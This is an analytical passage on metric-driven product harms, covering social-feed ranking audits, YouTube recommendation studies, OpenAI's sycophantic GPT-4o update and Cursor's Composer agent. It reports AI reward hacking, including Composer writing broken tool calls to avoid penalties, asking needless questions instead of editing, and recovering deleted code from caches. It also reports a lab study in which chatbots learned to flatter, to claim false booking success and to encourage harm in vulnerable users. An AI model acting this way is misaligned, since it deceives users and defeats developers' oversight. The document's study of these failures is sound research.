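| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
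| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The last two rows best show how such a problem escapes notice. If Twitter had asked people to rate the tweets in their feeds and averaged the answers, it would have concluded that ranking made the feed slightly better. Only the separate ratings for political tweets show that ranking chose political tweets people wanted less. The ranked tweets also made readers a little happier, not just angrier.

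Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by how much that person had said they wanted to see tweets like them. The new feed was less angry and less hostile, but hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore also a flawed proxy. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this problem.

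The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is not how people normally read Twitter. Like Twitter's holdout, the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because ranking influences what people write. Ranking also influences whom they follow, so the audit may understate ranking's full effect on content. The audit measured people's feelings just after they read a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

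### Changing a feed without the company's help

Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experimenting on a platform's features generally requires the company's collaboration, which is rare. Researchers can avoid this requirement by using a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends to someone's computer and rearranges them before they appear on the screen. This lets researchers assign people at random to different feeds.

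Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension either moved such posts down or added more of them for a week. The control groups' feeds stayed unaltered.

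People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals are wide, but effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what result the researchers hoped for.

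The first version of the paper reported no significant effect on engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A company that judged this change by time spent would probably have rejected it.

Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, cautions that nobody knows whether the effects persist. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) give some indication in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a longer trial that tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months. Some of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one inserted news from 95 credible sources. The sample consisted of the 9,386 people who kept the extension for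 at least a week and completed a survey, out of 17,095 who installed it.

On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, and the researchers don't know why the platforms differed. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had not refined its rankings with users, or because news about the other side is a bit depressing.

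Effects this small are a good example of diffuse harm. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 17,000 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues detected one with fewer, partly because they had also surveyed people beforehand, but their result was barely statistically significant. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, since their extension did not work on phones and gave writers no reason to change what they wrote, which is plausible but could not be tested in the trial.

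Outsiders can sometimes run an audit without an extension. X lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to use the one they were assigned. About three-quarters of the 4,965 who finished had been using the ranked feed before, and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure what happens both when people start using the ranked feed and when they stop.

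Switching to the ranked feed moved people's answers to questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these attitudes, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equally large shift in the liberal direction. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

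A likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed, and only about 1,200 of them finished the study.

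People can disagree about whether a change in political opinion is a harm, but the asymmetry matters for any baseline. A company that switches its algorithm off for some users, as Meta did in 2020, learns what those users do after years of using it, but not what they would have been like if they had never used it.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Outside warnings can also lack a baseline. Writers and researchers claimed for years that YouTube's recommendations were leading people to extreme political videos. Some audits seemed to support this claim, because bots or people who followed a fixed rule for clicking on recommendations were shown politically skewed videos. But studies of what users watched in ordinary use found no general drift towards extreme videos.

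Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* why neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Suppose a bot copies a person's viewing history, then follows recommendations and watches 10 far-right videos out of 60, while the person goes on to watch 20 (these figures are invented). The bot's result alone would look bad for YouTube, even though following the recommendations would have halved the number of far-right videos the person watched.

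The researchers built this comparison from real people's browsing histories, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random recommendation in the sidebar and one a random recommendation on the homepage.

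On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

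This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pushing most viewers towards extremes in 2023, but it provides little evidence about earlier years. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. The original warnings may have been correct at the time, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the old system to check. Their data also cover only desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

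The study also can't show how people acquired their viewing habits. It subtracts what the recommendation-following bot watched from what the real person watched, and attributes the difference to the person's own taste. But YouTube had already been making recommendations to these people. If those recommendations had gradually given someone a taste for far-right videos, as X's algorithm seems to have changed whom people follow, the method would still attribute that taste to the person. The study therefore measures only what the recommender adds to existing habits.

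### Did the warnings come from outside?

The cases so far do not show that outsiders usually notice first. Microsoft's own staff recognised Bing's false success, and Google's staff found ad blindness. BuzzFeed and several European parties complained to Facebook about its ranking, but the company had already learned from its own surveys that people thought their feeds were getting worse.

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Birch, a police official in Oakland, withdrew his own request to fund predictive policing software because he feared it would lead to even more disproportionate stops of minorities. He thought the software might reduce crime, but not by enough to justify that risk. Because the request was his, he could stop the purchase before the software did any harm, without an audit or a scandal to prompt him.

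Decisions like his seldom become public, which can badly distort a list of known cases. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose insiders catch 180 problems and outsiders catch 20. If the public hears about 5% of the first group and 90% of the second, it will know of 9 problems that insiders caught and 18 that outsiders caught. Someone reading the list might conclude that companies can't see their own mistakes, because outsiders caught two-thirds of the known problems, even though insiders caught nine in ten of all the problems.

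The record of outside warnings is selective too. Auditors favour famous platforms and harms they can measure from a browser, and an alarming claim tends to reach more people than a later correction. An audit also cannot show what the company already knew, such as whether Twitter's staff knew that people were less keen on the political tweets its ranking picked.

European law now gives outsiders somewhat more information about large online services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* notes that researchers can check the resulting reports with their own audits. The act also allows approved researchers to request unpublished data from these companies to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who want to randomly assign people to different feeds still need volunteers or the company's cooperation,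 because access to data does not include permission to run experiments.

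## Developers' accounts of products trained on user responses

Outside audits cannot show what a company already knew, but two developers have published accounts of what they knew about models trained on their users' responses. OpenAI described an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described two ways its agent avoided bad rewards without doing its job. Both companies chose what to disclose, and neither could report failures its staff never found. Journalists' interviews with OpenAI employees provide a partial check on OpenAI's account, but the evidence on Cursor comes almost entirely from its own staff.

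### How thumbs-up ratings tipped ChatGPT towards flattery

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

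The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can do this even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9 (all invented). If w is the share of the total reward that comes from approval, the frank answer's lead is

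0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at zero and three changes to the training each add 0.12 to it. With any one change alone, the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer 0.64. With all three, w rises to 0.36, and the flattering answer scores 0.71 to the frank answer's 0.69. Further training then makes flattery more likely, even though the difference is tiny.

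OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. The company was less sure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases but not, as far as it could tell, in general.

### Good numbers and an uneasy team

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. It had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made them part of the release process, and no test at launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times interviewed more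 than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for that report.

According to the reporters, engineers narrowed many candidate models to a handful and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and that it praised users extravagantly.

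The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal finding. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning seem vague, and employees may remember it as clearer than it was.

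In either version, competent people noticed a problem before launch but had no measurement of it that the deciding team would accept, only their judgment to set against favourable numbers. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model. The testers who gave the warning were not on the deciding team, but they were part of the official review and could talk to the model as much as they liked, though they could not block the release.

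A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and has a section against sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), posted about a week later, he wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had a test, but asked what it would have shown. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Managers might have simply weighed a poor sycophancy score against the A/B test, though a score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling.

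OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and it began the rollback on Monday.

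The public objected within two days to a model that users in the A/B test had liked. One likely reason for the difference is that the test counted ratings and return visits, and a person who enjoys a compliment may well give it a thumbs-up. Another is scale. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, gives the company's weekly users as 500 million. If one user in 10,000 objected strongly enough to post about it, that would be 50,000 people, but a test group of 50,000 would include only five of them. Readers could also judge the posted examples for themselves, just as anyone could see that Bing's broken search results were bad.

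### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG. The company kept GG anyway, because returning to an older version would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding.

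OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company changed only the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, and states that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. The GPT-4o in use that summer was therefore sycophantic roughly 3.2 times as often as GPT-5 among free users (1 ÷ 0.31) and 4 times as often among paying users (1 ÷ 0.25).

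That estimate may be somewhat high. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. If a similar grader measured the results, part of the fall may have come from GPT-5 learning to suit the grader. But this is unlikely to explain most of so large a fall.

Signs of trouble had appeared before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it.

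*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes how OpenAI built GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Pre-release versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and choose one. One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily use of ChatGPT "a 'wow' bump". Some employees warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

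So OpenAI seems to have caught only the sudden jump in flattery. Users compared HH with GG, the version they had talked to a week earlier, and the A/B test presumably did the same. Any flattery GG had added therefore counted as normal, and GG was the obvious version to restore when HH failed. A holdout group kept on a 2024 version might have shown how much the chatbot had changed, if someone had measured flattery as well as return visits. Neither OpenAI's account of the incident nor the Times gives sycophancy rates for GG and earlier versions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came before April.

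After Altman posted his remark, however, managers knew that GG flattered people and deliberately kept it for its improvements.

### Estimating how many users are in distress

Most people who disliked the flattery found it silly or irritating, but it may have been dangerous for a few users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises are, or which of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. The Journal reported that OpenAI is among those who consider it unsettled how far AI causes these illnesses.

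For much of this period, OpenAI's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company had studied emotional well-being once, in a project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began in 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may cause these outcomes, but people who are already lonely or unwell may also use chatbots more.

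The rates quoted earlier for psychosis or mania and for suicidal planning are estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. The table adds a third estimate, for emotional attachment, and converts all three to numbers of people using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
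| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong to more than one group. The share of messages about suicide also includes signs that are less explicit than those counted in the share of users.

These harms are diffuse. A tester who read 1,000 random messages would have about a 90% chance of finding none with signs of psychosis or mania (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Automatic detection is also difficult. Suppose a detector catches 95% of users who show these signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 700 in a million users show signs, the detector finds 665 of them but also flags 999 others, so three in five of its alarms are false. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

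Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis in one week, so both figures could be right.

The estimates have two other limits. OpenAI made them after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they don't describe the spring of 2025. They also don't show how the same people would have fared with a different model. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but that figure measures what the model wrote, not how people fared afterwards. To learn how the model affected them, OpenAI would have to follow similar people who use different models. Deliberately giving vulnerable people a model it suspected of harming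 them would be hard to justify, but when OpenAI releases a safer model in stages, it could randomise who gets it first and ask both groups how they are doing.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because in April OpenAI put the numbers ahead of testers who had noticed something wrong.

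In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. By August, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure would not have helped in April, since HH raised daily returns. Over a longer period, return visits would expose flattery only if people tired of it, and people who came to depend on a flattering chatbot would keep coming back.

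The commercial pressure continued. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. In December, another memo from Altman asked for "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and the company said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. In the invented example, the outcome depends on whether w stays below one third, and outsiders cannot check the real equivalent of w.

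GPT-5's colder tone upset some users, who wanted GPT-4o back, so Altman restored it for paying subscribers soon after replacing it. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. In October 2026 eight American states sued the company. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations.

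### A coding agent that retrains every five hours

Cursor's agent, Composer, changes software at a user's request. It reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains it on live use as often as every five hours. (SpaceX has since renamed Cursor, which is now Grok Build, as Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reported on 2 December.)

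In each cycle, Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version and converts billions of tokens, or fragments of text, into rewards. The training program then adjusts the model's weights. Engineers test the new version for significant regressions and release it if the results are good. The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version being updated. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

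Coding agents are mostly trained in simulations, which can copy a computer quite faithfully but not the person using it. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real user sessions avoids both problems.

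At one release every five hours, Cursor would make 33 updates a week, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. No team of expert testers could spend a day or two with each version, and Cursor would have released nine updates in the two days OpenAI spent watching HH after its release. Most of the checking therefore has to be automatic.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Edit survival is probably a better proxy for code quality than a thumbs-up, because people who keep bad code have to keep working with it. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they do not list all the rewards. If Cursor also trained Composer on kept edits and dissatisfied messages, as seems likely, the test shows that training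 improved the measures it targeted, but not whether the code got better.

### A broken call that cost nothing

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. That probably looked like ordinary data cleaning, but Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

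Suppose a completed task earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a certain hard task. Trying earns, on average,

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

Cursor throws away examples with a broken call, so a broken call earns 0. Trying the task earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the agent's success rate. At 30% success, trying earns −0.4, so a broken call is the better choice, as it is whenever p is below 50%. At 80% success, trying earns +0.6, and the agent does its job normally.

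A discarded example cannot directly reward a broken call, so in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the effect comes from the examples that remain. Honest attempts at hard tasks mostly receive −1, so training makes them less likely and makes the model's other options at that point more likely, including writing a broken call.

The hack would also make a chart of average reward look better. Suppose Composer gets 600 easy tasks and 400 hard ones, and completes 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones.

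| Out of 1,000 tasks (fictional) | Tries everything | Breaks its calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 600 | 480 |
| Examples that count in training | 1,000 | 600 |
| Average reward per counted example | +0.20 | +0.60 |

The average reward triples, even though users get a fifth fewer tasks done, because the failures are no longer in the data. Dissatisfied people drop out of the data in the same way when they stop using a product. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, attempting the task is better whenever the chance of success is above zero.

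### Questions in place of edits

The other hack was harder to define as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

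Here too, a sensible metric, the share of edits that users keep, could have been misleading. Suppose Composer edits code for 60 easy requests, where users keep 90% of the edits, and 30 hard ones, where they keep 40%. Users keep 66 of the 90 edits, or 73%. Then Composer starts asking questions instead of editing on 25 of the hard requests. Users now keep 56 of 65 edits, or 86%. The metric would show a large improvement, although users would end up with ten fewer useful edits.

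In this example, the overall edit rate falls from 90% to 65%, which makes the hack visible. Cursor's engineers noticed the actual decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. The aggregate figure exposed the exploitation because the hack affected a large share of ordinary sessions and because avoiding edits could not improve the edit rate. At OpenAI, by contrast, ratings and return visits rose as the model flattered users more.

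Plotting the rate over time probably also helped, because declines too small to see from one release to the next add up, and Cursor can make 33 releases in a week.

### Do real users make hacks harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time reinforcement learning creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that the hacks are also more likely to be exposed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect serves as a bug report.

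Their own examples only partly support this. A user who asks for a change and gets an error or an unnecessary question will be annoyed within minutes. Yet training favoured both behaviours, because Cursor discarded the sessions with broken calls and didn't penalise Composer for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the unnecessary questions, but don't explain how they discovered the broken calls. Users' annoyance corrects a model only if it affects the reward or reaches an engineer who can act on it. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't cover reward hacking, which happens where the reward fails to capture what users want.

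Developers can also catch cheating in simulations that involve no users. Cursor's later *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model once recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found and diagnosed these problems with AI monitoring agents. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions milder habits that staff spotted during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Staff sometimes corrected these habits with extra rewards.

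Still, real use rules out some hacks. Users with real requests haven't deleted the answer from their own programs, so the agent has nothing to recover from a cache. When a hack makes the agent visibly useless, people complain or leave. Real use is least likely to rule out shortcuts that satisfy the user at first. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback depends on what the user can notice in that time. The last three rows of the table are invented examples.

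| Behaviour | What the user notices within an hour |
|---|---|
| Broken tool call | The task fails |
| Unnecessary question | A delay, and no code |
| Hiding an error message without fixing its cause | The error has gone |
| Weakening a test so that faulty code passes | All tests pass |
| Leaving out a check on who may open a file | Nothing, because the user has permission |

Users would punish the first two if the reward took account of their reactions. They might well reward the other three.

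### Code that people keep and later have to repair

Jackson and colleagues report how often edits persisted, but not how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or how many of those edits later needed repair. Users may keep faulty code, and a simple calculation shows how training could come to favour such code.

Suppose Composer can fix a bug with a careful repair or with a quick patch that hides the symptom. Users keep 80% of the repairs, and 2% of those cause a failure within three months. They keep 90% of the patches, but 20% of those cause a failure in the same period. If a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1, the repair averages 0.6 and the patch 0.8, so training favours the patch. But if each later failure is as bad for the user as ten rejected edits, the repair's average value is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.44, and the patch's is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = −1.0.

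A model that retrains every five hours is updated more than 430 times in three months, so the habit could be well established before many of the failures appeared. The charts that exposed Cursor's known hacks would not reveal it, because Composer would edit as often as before, users would keep more of its edits, and fewer of them would send dissatisfied messages. CursorBench might reveal it, because it includes specific measures of code quality, but only if those measures cover the particular fault.

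A company could measure delayed defects by keeping a holdout group of users on a fixed version of the model, waiting three months, and comparing how often they and other users had to repair code they had accepted. The comparison is essential because human programmers also write faulty code. By the standard formula, distinguishing a failure rate of 3% from one of 2% takes about 3,800 accepted edits per group, or several times as many if each person contributes a lot of edits. A popular coding tool could collect that many quickly. The harm in this example is far more common than a mental health crisis among ChatGPT's users, and the delay is the main obstacle to detecting it.

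Tracing a failure to its cause would be harder. In three months other people may have rewritten the code around an edit, and a fault may lie in how two edits interact. The results would also be about a version that Cursor had long since replaced. Engineers could still use them to check whether their rewards favour code that fails later, and change the rewards if so.

Longer tasks will change what users notice. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and to receive rarer but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result. That should help expose features that don't work, but it may make hidden faults easier to miss, because each judgment covers more code. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines. A developer who reviews that much in 20 minutes reads about nine lines a minute. With ten times as much code, they would have to read 90 lines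 a minute or skip most of them to finish in the same time. Smith says verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI. If people accept code because they have no time to check it, their acceptance is weaker evidence of its quality.

A single reward for a long task also gives little information about each step. Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, its engineers therefore inserted a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model had gone wrong. They then trained the model to act without the hint as it would have with it. This method only corrects mistakes that someone has already identified, so it cannot help with a fault that has not yet caused a failure or been found by a reviewer.

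## Laboratory experiments on training with user feedback

OpenAI changed several parts of ChatGPT's training at once in the April 2025 update that made it flatter people, so its account of that update cannot isolate the effect of user feedback. In a laboratory, researchers can train a well-behaved model on users' approval alone and see how it then treats those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) reported such an experiment in November 2024, five months before the ChatGPT update.

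### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then used the new version in the next round. They stopped when ratings no longer rose.

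They did this in four settings, at first with users who all rewarded harmful replies.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling, that the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, which the booking tool fails to complete | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
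| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot learned these habits within a few rounds, although its earlier safety training discouraged them and new behaviour arose only through random variation in its replies.

In the booking setting, users cannot see the tool's error message. They tend to rate the chatbot poorly if it admits that the booking failed, but are pleased if it reports success. A real customer would discover the truth only at the airport, after giving the rating, so even a careful user would reward the lie.

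### Two users in a hundred

Probably not everyone who asks a chatbot for help with an addiction would reward it for encouraging them to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% gave high ratings to harmful replies. The chatbot's background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful habits among the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice.

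An invented example shows why training favours targeting exploitable users. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 5 points but lowers everyone else's by 5. A chatbot that encourages everybody loses an average of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 5 = 4.8 points per conversation. One that encourages only the exploitable users gains an average of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points, and the other 98% of users notice no difference.

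The chatbot could identify exploitable users without a description of them as gullible. In one variant, exploitable users differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to identify them by that preference. In another, half of the users were exploitable and both kinds began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

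A reviewer who read 200 of the therapy conversations would almost certainly find a harmful one. But most people use a general chatbot for other things, so a random sample of all its conversations could easily include none of the harmful ones.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. The researchers asked a version trained with 10% exploitable users to write down its reasons before replying. A fictional man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him through his shifts. When notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the dose, reasoning that this would help him keep his job, but it warned him against a relapse when they described him as willing to examine his addiction. The harmful advice almost always came with an appeal to the user's well-being.

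### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. In the sycophancy tests, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question or asks for comments on a poem they claim to like. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. None of these prompts includes a vulnerable person asking for permission, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

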